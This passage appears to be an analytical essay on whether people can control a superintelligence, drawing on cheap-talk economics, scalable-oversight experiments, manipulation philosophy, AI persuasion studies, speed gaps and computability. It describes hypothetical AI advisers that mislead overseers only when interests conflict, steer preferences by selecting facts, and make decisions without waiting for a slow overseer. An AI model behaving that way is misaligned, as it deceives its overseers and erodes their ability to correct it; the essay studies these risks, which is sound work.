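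Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they conflicted. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the workers' advice, which was more informative than the simplest theory predicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers made the advice more informative, since honest messages are more useful to workers when some managers believe them. An adviser who behaved this way could give an overseer excellent advice for years and mislead her only in the cases that mattered, where their interests conflicted.

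With these payoffs, a manager who delegates should leave all three projects open if the chance of conflict is below 30%. She would earn only 10 in the rare bad case, but C is the best project for both of them in one of the other states. If she instead lost 10,000 from C in the bad case, she should forbid it unless the chance of conflict was below about 0.3%. An overseer who fears a catastrophe therefore needs much stronger evidence of alignment than an investor does before delegating.

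### Who frames the question, and who can read the answer

The investor at least knows what she is deciding, but a superintelligence might choose which questions its overseer sees and which options they include. Suppose it asks how high a town's flood wall should be and gives the overseer perfect advice about the height. She makes a good decision about the wall but never hears that the town could have moved uphill for less money. She couldn't approve that plan, even though she has formal authority over every proposal she receives.

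The models also assume that the decider can work out what a message implies. The investor has to know the adviser's bias and reason about what he would say in each situation. Ottaviani compares her with a naive investor, who follows the recommendation and so delegates the decision without meaning to. When an adviser can't tell which kind of client he has, he exaggerates. If half his clients are naive and b is 0.05, there is an equilibrium in which he recommends 0.10 more than the right amount. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.10 and learn x exactly. The naive ones lose 0.01, four times what they would lose if every client were naive.

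An overseer much less intelligent than her adviser will probably be closer to the naive client. She may know that the AI is biased but be unable to work out how the bias affects a particular report. Her wishes are also fixed in the models, but an AI that supplies most of her information may be able to change them.

### Getting real authority back

One response is to consult several AIs. The simplest scheme in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a survey of cheap-talk theory, is to ask two informed advisers the same question and, if their answers differ, take an action that both hate. Neither gains by lying if the other tells the truth. But the scheme is fragile because an honest mistake also produces a disagreement. If each adviser has a small chance of being mistaken and their biases are large, no equilibrium on a one-dimensional question like the investor's reveals everything.

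The decider has a better chance of getting honest advice when a question has several dimensions. Suppose one adviser wants too much money for hospitals and another wants too much for schools. The decider can ask the first only about schools and the second only about hospitals, so that neither has a reason to lie. This works only if the advisers are biased in different directions, and two copies of the same AI would presumably have the same bias. It can also fail if the total budget is limited, because the first adviser could then understate what schools need to leave more money for hospitals. An intermediary who passes on an expert's advice can also help if the two have opposing biases. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that for some degrees of conflict, a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias does better by keeping the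 decision than by delegating it.

Verification changes the problem more fundamentally. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a family of models in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. If the overseer can check whatever the AI shows her, and she knows it could have shown her more, she can treat silence as a bad sign. A program that passes a test she understands, or a proof that a simple checker accepts, gives her information that doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

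Audits work best when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of embezzlement and tax evasion, where more checking makes people behave better. An auditor could similarly check whether an AI had copied itself to a forbidden server, but could not look up whether it had proposed the best of a thousand plans. An overseer can also let the AI act and overrule it afterwards, as shareholders sometimes replace a board. Overruling is difficult at that stage, so she will do it only for large errors, and some errors may be irreversible.

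Researchers test such arrangements under the name "scalable oversight", which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as the search for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. In the simplest, "consultancy", one AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an ordinary user deciding whether to trust a chatbot is in much the same position as this judge. When experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when they heard two AIs debate. The consultant caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

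In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a fairer comparison, in which no AI had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In one of those three, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and the proposer 62.5%. The critic raised the judge's score, which weighs right and wrong answers equally, by 14 percentage points.

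In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judges checked claims much less often after it had spoken, taking its objection on trust. An overseer who does the same has only added a second adviser whose claims go unchecked. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Their tasks also had answers that a computer could check, and nobody told the proposers to mislead the judge, so the results are better evidence about catching mistakes than about catching deception.

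Very weak judges may need a different arrangement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI advisers worked through their disagreements together than when the advisers debated. Stronger judges did slightly worse with collaboration. The result comes from a single pair of advisers. It is also hard to reconcile with the theory of competing advisers, which relies on the advisers opposing each other. Two AIs that settle their differences could settle on something that suits them both.

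The size of the gap in ability also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured it with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, in four games that included debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They also studied chains in which each overseer supervises a somewhat stronger one. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), success rates fell below 52% for systems 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about 91% of the possible points. Debate gave the best results of the four games, but its success rate also fell as the stronger system improved. Nobody knows how many points would separate a superintelligence from the people overseeing it.

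## When the AI can shape what the overseer wants

Debates and audits help an overseer find out whether an AI is giving her what she wants, but they help much less if the AI has influenced what she wants. Suppose a mayor has to choose between trams and buses and, left to herself, would be equally likely to choose either. The city's planning AI favours trams. After a year of its briefings, there is a 95% chance that she will choose trams, and the AI will build whichever she orders.

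By the measures used so far, she has complete control. The AI follows her order every time, so her success and her decisiveness are both 100%. It need not have lied to her or resisted correction. But it gets its trams 95% of the time, nearly twice as often as if it had kept quiet.

The result of the counterfactual test depends on when we imagine her wanting something different. If she had wanted buses on the day she gave the order, the city would have got them. But if she had wanted buses a year earlier, the briefings would probably have changed her mind, and the city would still have got trams. Watching for when to stop the AI doesn't help either, because she judges the AI by wishes it helped to form.

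### The claim that every choice is predetermined

*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author describes himself as confused, sets out a much stronger version of this worry. On this view, a superintelligence would understand people better than they understand themselves and could bring about any outcome it wanted, so all their choices would be predetermined. Control would be an illusion even if the AI meant well, and its makers could at most give it the goal of preserving people's experience of choosing. The post contrasts this with the view that people could confine the AI, or insulate human decision-making from it, well enough to stay in charge.

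The argument for the first view treats predicting a choice, causing it and bypassing the chooser's reasoning as the same thing. A woman married for forty years may know that her husband will order the fish, but he still chooses it. Her prediction depends on his taste, and would have been different if he preferred lamb. A perfect predictor would differ from her only in never being wrong. One reply to the post points out that if the universe is deterministic, all our choices are predetermined anyway. If that makes control an illusion, then nobody has ever controlled anything, even a bicycle, and we have no control for a superintelligence to take away.

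Causing someone's choice doesn't necessarily remove their control over it. If a doctor tells a patient that his mole is malignant and he has it removed, she has caused his decision. But the decision still depended on whether the mole was malignant. If it had been harmless, she would have told him so, and he would have kept it. Hypnotising him into the operation would be different, because he would have agreed even if the mole had been harmless.

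So the post needs to show that a superintelligence would use its abilities to determine what people choose. Several commenters doubt this. One imagines an AI that could manipulate people but doesn't want to, so it carries out their wishes as they intended. Another asks how much slack the AI's preferences would have. With none, it would arrange for you to sip your water at 10:04:22 instead of 10:04:25 if that were even slightly better, but with some slack it could foresee when you would drink and leave the choice to you. A third suggests that chaotic effects might keep much of human life beyond any finite intelligence's control.

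However, an AI that predicts well can steer someone without bypassing her reasoning. Suppose the planning AI knows a thousand true and relevant facts about trams and buses, and the mayor has time to hear ten. If it can predict how she would respond to any ten, it can pick a set that leads her to choose trams, even though another set would have led her to choose buses. She reasons sensibly about what she hears, but her conclusion depends more on the AI's preference than on the merits of trams.

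We can detect this by varying the AI's aims instead of the overseer's. If the AI had favoured buses, would the mayor now want buses? Would the patient have heard a different diagnosis from a doctor who earned nothing from operations? A "yes" shows that the wish came partly from the adviser's aims. It doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong, because a teacher who loves chemistry will produce more chemists than one who loves Latin.

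### When influence becomes manipulation

We need an account of manipulation to say what would be wrong with such influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call these tactics manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what they share.

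One proposal is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation, and choosing which ten facts a mayor hears doesn't completely bypass the mayor's.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the mayor's case better, since she can't see the 990 facts she wasn't told. The usual counterexamples are nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative but hard to miss. Radim Belohrad holds that the influencer's intention has to be hidden, even if the influence isn't. But an AI could announce that it favoured trams and had chosen its facts accordingly. Its influence and its intention would then both be open, and the mayor still wouldn't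 know the other 990 facts.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his view, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, Irving manipulates Tonya if he tries to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. An overseer can use this criterion by asking whether the AI is trying to get her to believe, want or feel something that the AI itself considers mistaken or inappropriate. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says the account avoids the counterexamples that defeated its rivals, but argues that it "fails where it matters most".

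One difficulty is that the account is what Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls influencer-centred. If the planning AI sincerely thinks that everyone should adore trams, it violates none of its own norms by making the mayor adore them, whatever method it uses. Another AI might have no opinion about what people should feel, and have learned only to say whatever keeps them talking.

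*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the most useful of these when nobody can tell what a machine intends. A recommender system, for example, may do better if its users become more predictable. The more easily a system can influence people, the more likely it is to have a reason to do so. A superintelligence would probably have more such reasons than current chatbots do, unless its developers found a way to remove them.

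### Why the AI can't stay neutral

An AI can't talk to its overseer without influencing her, so she can't avoid the problem by telling it not to. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than that 10% die. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first, and the order may also influence the patient.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested how neutral a chatbot can be. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas and to complete a questionnaire about their own values. Most participants discussed one of the dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to support people's reasoning without advocating values or recommending a decision. The rest read a fixed text that AI had written.

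People who had used any of the three chatbots gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than people who had only read AI text. The difference was about a third to a half of a standard deviation, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, for which nobody used AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values had shifted. Every group saw AI text, so the experiment measured only the added effect of conversation over reading alone.

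Some defenders of "nudges", which steer people towards better choices without forcing them, argue that if every way of presenting a decision pushes people somewhere, then choosing the push deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a job applicant on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that he would have bumped into people anyway doesn't excuse this.

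The LessWrong post suggests that an AI could leave people in control only if its makers forced it to treat the human skull as a black box it must not influence. At best, that would stop the AI from trying to influence people, but its words would still affect them. If it ignored those effects, it might not notice when it was doing harm.

### Which wishes should count

If the AI can't avoid influencing its overseer, it needs a standard for judging its influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare several. In their model, a person is in some cognitive state θ at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what the AI does. The AI influences her if her states follow a different course from the one they would have followed if it had done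 nothing:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI's policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | doing nothing).

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to normal. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each moment, three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

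| Whose wishes count | What the AI does to the original Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps | It gains by creating wishes that are easy to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in one step | It gains by making him approve of the result |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
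| Those he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | It can't aim to improve on how he would have changed by himself |
| Those of every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | Often it may do nothing at all |

Holding the AI to what a person wanted before it arrived seems to protect him from its influence, but the AI then keeps serving his old wishes even if he changes his mind for good reasons. Serving those wishes can also change what he wants. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing to pursue it. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves only his original wish.

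One test is to compare a person with how he would have been without the AI. This allows for changes of mind, and it would show that the mayor's briefings had moved her from 50% to 95%. But people go to teachers and therapists to become different from how they would otherwise have been. People without AI are also subject to outside influence. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons had filled with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. The test would also get harder to apply over time. If everyone in the city had consulted AI for thirty years, it would have influenced the mayor's newspapers, colleagues and schooling, and nobody could say what she would have wanted without it.

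The remaining candidate is what the person would endorse on reflection. This permits therapy, because most patients are glad they changed and would still be glad if they learned how it happened. But Bob the conspiracy theorist also endorses his conversion. To rule that out, the reflection has to be done by a version of Bob that the influence hasn't changed, and somebody has to choose which version. The council that tried to work out what better-informed ants would want faced the same choice, and nothing in the ants' minds determined which version to use.

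*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which reflective conversations with an AI made people more intellectually humble than a control group. The difference was just as large 14 days later. Most people would probably endorse becoming humbler, but one of Irving's tactics was to make Tonya doubt her judgement so that she would rely on his. The two cases differ mainly in whether the doubt is justified, which is hard to judge for someone who has just learned to doubt herself.

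Carroll and colleagues also propose a standard that avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. The AI may follow a plan only if every self the person could become would expect to do at least as well under it as if the AI did nothing. This would reliably prevent conversions like Bob's, but it would also forbid much of what people want, since some possible self would object to almost any important change.

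They point out that the same scores could also describe influence that seems good. Suppose a child hates her first piano lesson and scores it −100, but then comes to love playing and scores every later lesson +100. Judged by the scores alone, parents who insist on that first lesson do to her what the AI does to Bob. To tell the cases apart, we have to know what playing the piano and believing conspiracy theories are like, and how each person came to want them. A baseline compares only where people end up, so no baseline can replace an account of manipulation.

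### How much influence AI has now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well AI persuades people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, professional canvassers 6.9 points more, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3 points more. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

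AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it says. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims, which people could hardly tell from accurate ones, seemed to work about as well. People heard the arguments openly and thought about them, so the AI didn't bypass their reasoning in any obvious way, but they would probably have been persuaded even if the claims had been false.

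These results fall far short of AI predetermining people's choices. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

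An overseer's wishes also depend on her values, which might be harder to change than her opinion of a policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for a milder view if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter one if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 on average. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral topics.

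This is weaker evidence than it looks. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something twice, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Ratings for the neutral topics stayed steady, but they started near the middle on average, so they wouldn't show this drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the study is small and needs repeating.

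Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured whom people wanted to talk to before and after a month of using ChatGPT. With OpenAI's help, they had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned the topics at random. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal topics and fell by 1.2 among those who discussed impersonal ones, which suggests that the personal conversations caused the change. They measured stated preferences at the end of the month, so it isn't clear whether the change lasted or affected whom people turned to.

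Some of this may be ordinary learning. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI about an emotional experience found it more supportive than they had expected. Someone who tries a new food and likes it hasn't been manipulated, and the same may be true here. But learning doesn't easily explain the results of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a set of randomised trials with 3,534 people. Over four weeks with AI that sought a relationship with its users, how much people wanted to continue stopped matching how much they enjoyed the conversations. They also saw no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

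In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose what the AI argued for. The results therefore show how much an AI can influence people when someone else sets its aims, but not whether it would use that influence for aims of its own. The results also come mostly from single conversations with strangers, whereas an overseer might consult the same AI every day for years. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

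Researchers could detect these effects because they had other participants to compare with. A mayor can't compare herself with a mayor who never read the briefings, but she could have one deputy learn about trams and buses without the AI's help and another take briefings from an AI that favours buses. If all three ended up wanting trams, she would have some reason to think that her own preference didn't come from her AI adviser. This would be weaker evidence if the first deputy read newspapers that the same AI had helped to write.

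## Whether a slower and simpler mind can steer a faster one

Control here means steering, in which the overseer keeps directing the AI while it works. The mayor might have to wait three months for her deputies to do their reading before she could find out whether her wish for trams was her own. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as she did could do more than 12 years of work in that time. Some writers think a gap this large would make control impossible or worthless, even if the AI were trying to help.

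The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case. He is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 statement on superintelligence did not define "controllably". Three weeks later, the institute released his essay *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025), which defines meaningful human control by five requirements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. He had described much the same list more plainly that July in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025). The overseer should be able to understand what the AI is doing and why, change its goals, change what it can and can't do, say no to it, and turn it off.

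Aguirre argues that people could not have this kind of control over a superintelligence. If its aims conflicted with theirs, they would be unable to restrain something faster and more strategic than themselves. Competition between companies would also push developers to delegate more and check less. But he thinks control would fail even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make it "either impossible or meaningless".

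Aguirre separates control from alignment. In an interview, he says that parents are aligned with their children but not controlled by them, whereas an employee may disagree with the chief executive about everything and still do what she says. He expects superintelligence to be uncontrollable, so he thinks people would probably need alignment to survive it.

### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

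His main illustration is a human chief executive who experiences one day for every 50 that pass at her rapidly growing company.

| Time for the chief executive | Time for the company |
|---|---|
| Ten-minute coffee break | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| One-hour meeting | Just over two days |
| Eight hours' sleep | Nearly 17 days |
| One day | 50 days |
| Two-week holiday | Nearly two years |

In the newsletter *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, retells the story and finds it "quite persuasive". The staff in it mean well, but they can't wait weeks for someone to wake up, so they find ways to bypass her and move as many decisions as they can to people who work at the company's pace.

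She quickly falls behind. Suppose the staff need one decision from her for each day they work. She then gets 50 questions in each of her days, and at ten minutes each they take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so she can just about keep up if she does nothing else. Suppose also that the number of questions doubles every company year, which lasts 7.3 of her days. A month later she is getting about 17 times as many questions and has 35 seconds for each.

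No present AI is a clear case of a faster mind steered by a slower and simpler one. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. Three extra colleagues working at ordinary speed could produce the same output, so the figure doesn't show that the agents think faster. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people.

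Overseeing many systems is a different problem from overseeing one fast system. Aguirre says that nobody could oversee 50 autonomous systems working in parallel any better than one system working 50 times as fast. But people have long overseen large numbers of workers by appointing more supervisors. That doesn't help much with a single very fast worker, because each supervisor still needs ten minutes to read a ten-minute report.

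How much a delay matters depends on how fast things get worse in the meantime. If a mistake doubles in cost every T days of company time, and the executive takes d of her own days to correct it, its cost grows by a factor of

2^(50d/T).

If d is one day and T is ten days, the harm from the mistake grows 32-fold before the executive corrects it. If T is a year, the harm grows by about 10%. She is equally slow in both cases, but her slowness does much harm only in the first.

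Many physical processes, such as concrete setting, take the same time however intelligent the agent is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) therefore argues that any explosion in AI's competence would be slow, with major breakthroughs taking months to years, because each real-world test takes time that intelligence can't remove. It makes an exception for purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed or changes to cloud computing systems, where nothing physical has to happen before an action takes effect. There, the overseer may learn of a decision only from its results. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes a similar point about managers who review a self-changing system once a day, who only recognise afterwards what it did and can't control it in real time. For an AI running at 50 times human speed, a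 daily review would come once every seven weeks of its own time.

### What it costs to ask

The staff bypass their executive because waiting for decisions slows them down too much. Aguirre imagines himself as a willing worker who runs a thousand times faster than his overseer, who has told him to invent a fusion reactor. He wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but he would have to wait hours or days of his own time for her answer. He says he would probably make many such decisions himself, because otherwise he would be "super hamstrung".

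An AI wouldn't have to find waiting as annoying as Aguirre would. If it wants whatever its overseer wants, and she wants it to ask, it can ask and wait. The cost then falls on her, and it is possible to calculate. Suppose the AI works s times as fast as a person, does w hours of work by its own clock between questions, and waits a hours by her clock for each answer. Its overall speed, compared with a person who works without interruption, is

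w / (w/s + a).

Suppose an AI stops to ask its overseer a question each time it finishes work that would take a person an hour, and she takes five minutes to answer. If the AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it works 9.7 times as fast overall. If it thinks a thousand times as fast, it works 11.9 times as fast. It can't exceed 12 times at any thinking speed, because it still has to wait five minutes for each answer. Aguirre likewise observes that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback runs at its overseer's speed.

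So the gap in speed doesn't stop her from steering a willing AI, but waiting for her answers reduces how much work the AI gets done, and the loss grows with the AI's speed. A competitor who let an equally fast AI answer its own questions would get about five times as much work from it at a speed of 50, and 84 times as much at a speed of a thousand. Aguirre's worry about competition applies most strongly here, since few companies would accept that handicap for long.

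She could reduce the delay by having the AI ask less often. With one question for every 40 hours of work, the AI that is 50 times as fast would still manage 45 times human speed. But she is too slow to read through a week's decisions and choose which one to be asked about, so the AI has to judge which one she would want to make herself. She gets to make the decisions that matter most to her only if it judges well. Otherwise, she may spend her five minutes on something trivial, such as the colour of the reactor's control room.

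Speed and complexity affect Aguirre's five requirements differently, even when the AI cooperates fully:

| Requirement | Effect of the gap in speed | Effect of the gap in complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | The overseer reads about work the AI finished long ago | She can follow only a simplified account |
| Goal modification | Small, because she seldom changes the goal | She may not foresee what the new goal will lead to |
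| Behavioural boundaries | Small, because she sets them in advance | She can't forbid what she has no concept of |
| Decision override | The AI acts before she can refuse, unless it waits | She can't tell which decisions to refuse |
| Emergency shutdown | She gives the order late, but the AI still obeys it | She may not recognise an emergency |

A cooperative AI can make up for much of the difference in speed by waiting for its overseer, but this doesn't work as well for the difference in complexity, because she may be unable to understand some things however much time she has.

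### Ten weights and a hundred parcels

In the interview, Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. But a fern couldn't control even a bicycle, because it has no wishes about where the bicycle goes and no way to express any. A human overseer has wishes and can express them. General Motors is also far more complicated than the person who runs it. No chief executive could personally design its engines, run its payroll and negotiate with all its suppliers, but chief executives have closed factories and discontinued models.

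A gap in ability doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as what AI can do minus people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. It adds that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not establish that control has failed. To judge whether control is adequate, we need to know what the overseer's limited abilities prevent her from doing.

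W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave part of the answer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). According to his law of requisite variety, a regulator can hold an outcome steady only if its responses have enough variety to match the variety in the disturbances. By "variety" he meant the number of different states that something can take.

Suppose a regulator has to balance a parcel on a pair of scales. The parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 99, so there are 100 possible disturbances, and each needs a different counterweight. The regulator can add only 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 kilograms, which gives it ten responses. It adds 70 for a parcel of 73, which leaves the scales off by 3. Across all the parcels, the scales can end up off by 0 to 9 kilograms, which is ten different outcomes.

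No cleverer choice of ten counterweights would do better. With 100 parcels and ten responses, the regulator must use at least one response for ten or more parcels. Those parcels all have different weights, so the same counterweight leaves a different imbalance for each. In general, if different disturbances always produce different outcomes under the same response, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

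The limit gets worse if the regulator can't distinguish the disturbances clearly. If it could sort parcels only into five weight classes, it would have to treat every parcel in a class alike, so it would use at most five of its responses and leave at least 20 outcomes.

By this standard, overseeing a superintelligence seems hopeless. The AI could do an enormous number of different things, and its overseer can tell only some of them apart and give only so many instructions in a day. She would fail if she had to meet everything it did with the right response of her own.

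But she doesn't have to, because she needs variety only over the outcomes she cares about. If the scales are for loading a ship and nobody minds an imbalance of less than 10 kilograms, all ten outcomes count as balanced, and ten responses are enough. Likewise, a taxi passenger needs only enough words to tell apart the places he might want to go. He doesn't need to understand the engine or have a response ready for each pothole and pedestrian. If he says "the station", the driver takes him there, and would have taken him to the hospital if he had asked for that instead.

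This works only because the driver deals with the potholes and pedestrians in good faith. Suppose the regulator at the scales hires an assistant with weights from 0 to 9 kilograms. Together they have 100 combinations, exactly enough to balance every parcel. But if the assistant wants the scales to tip, he can put his weights on the side with the parcel. The worst imbalance is then 18 kilograms, up from 9 when the regulator worked alone. The assistant has as much variety as before, but he uses it against the regulator. An overseer who lets a superintelligence handle everything she can't follow relies on it in the same way, so whether she has control depends on the AI's alignment.

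Aguirre is right that control and alignment are different, but his claim that control would be impossible or meaningless even with a perfectly aligned AI is too strong. If the AI wants whatever its overseer wants, she controls the choices she can name, because the outcome follows her wish and would have been different if she had wished for something else. Her control would be meaningless only if none of those choices mattered. A passenger who could choose the radio station but not the destination would have very little control. How much control an overseer would have depends on how many of the important choices she understands well enough to name, and Conitzer's ants could name few of theirs.

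The passenger is also safer than she would be. He can see the streets, knows roughly how long the journey takes, and can complain or get out at a red light. The driver is no more intelligent than he is and fears losing his licence. These few checks are therefore enough to catch a driver who is going badly wrong, and the passenger has to trust him only on small things. The checks get weaker as the driver becomes harder to understand.

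A mechanism whose behavior is well understood can also make up for a controller's lack of variety, even without good faith. When a car brakes hard on ice, its anti-lock system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, much faster than a driver could. Because engineers understood the system and tested it before they sold the car, it adds to the driver's variety and lets a slow driver steer a fast process.

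The overseer might use other AIs in the same way, to watch and check the one she can't follow. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested that AI monitoring could help people stay in control, and that aligned AIs could stay ahead of misaligned ones. *Being Against Handoverism* reports his view but replies that even this would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and concedes that it has no good way to set or enforce one. The monitors would be fast enough, but unless somebody has established how they behave, as engineers have for brakes, the overseer has to trust them too. *Human-controllable AI* adds that every technical measure meant to improve control makes the whole system more complex, which can weaken control.

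### What no program can decide

Computer science bears on whether anyone could establish how a superintelligence behaves. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can detect harm in every possible program. Their proof relies on a much older result by Alan Turing.

A perfect harm checker would take any program and its input and always correctly determine whether running the program on that input would harm people. For any harmless calculation, we could write a program that carries out the calculation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful. This program would cause harm exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker's result would also show whether the calculation ever finishes.

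Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every calculation, whether it will ever finish. If one could, someone could write a program that requests a prediction about itself and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "it finishes" and stopping if the answer is "it never finishes". Either answer would be wrong. It follows that a perfect harm checker can't exist either.

The proof is valid, but it isn't specific to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to superintelligence because such a system could run any program, so a checker would have to handle all of them. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody concludes from this that every laptop is out of control, because a machine that can run a harmful program won't necessarily run one.

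The impossibility also depends on requiring a correct yes or no every time. A checker could instead answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and an overseer could run only the programs labeled "safe". She would sometimes reject a harmless program, but the proof doesn't rule out a checker whose "safe" verdicts are all correct. Asking only about a fixed number of steps also removes the impossibility. We can find out whether a calculation finishes within a billion steps by running it for that many. But to check for harm this way, we would need a faithful simulation of the people the program might affect.

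Programmers already write particular programs whose behaviour they can prove, as CSER's reply to Alfonseca and colleagues recommended. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, a kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). They proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires, provided the hardware and a few other components work correctly. They had written the kernel with that proof in mind.

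The example also shows how far anyone is from doing the same for a superintelligence. The seL4 proof took around 20 person-years. A large language model contains billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody wrote them with a proof in mind. Aguirre allows that a path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems built with extreme care and extended gradually. He thinks it would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". That claim is about what developers are doing, so it could be true even though the computability argument doesn't rule the path out.

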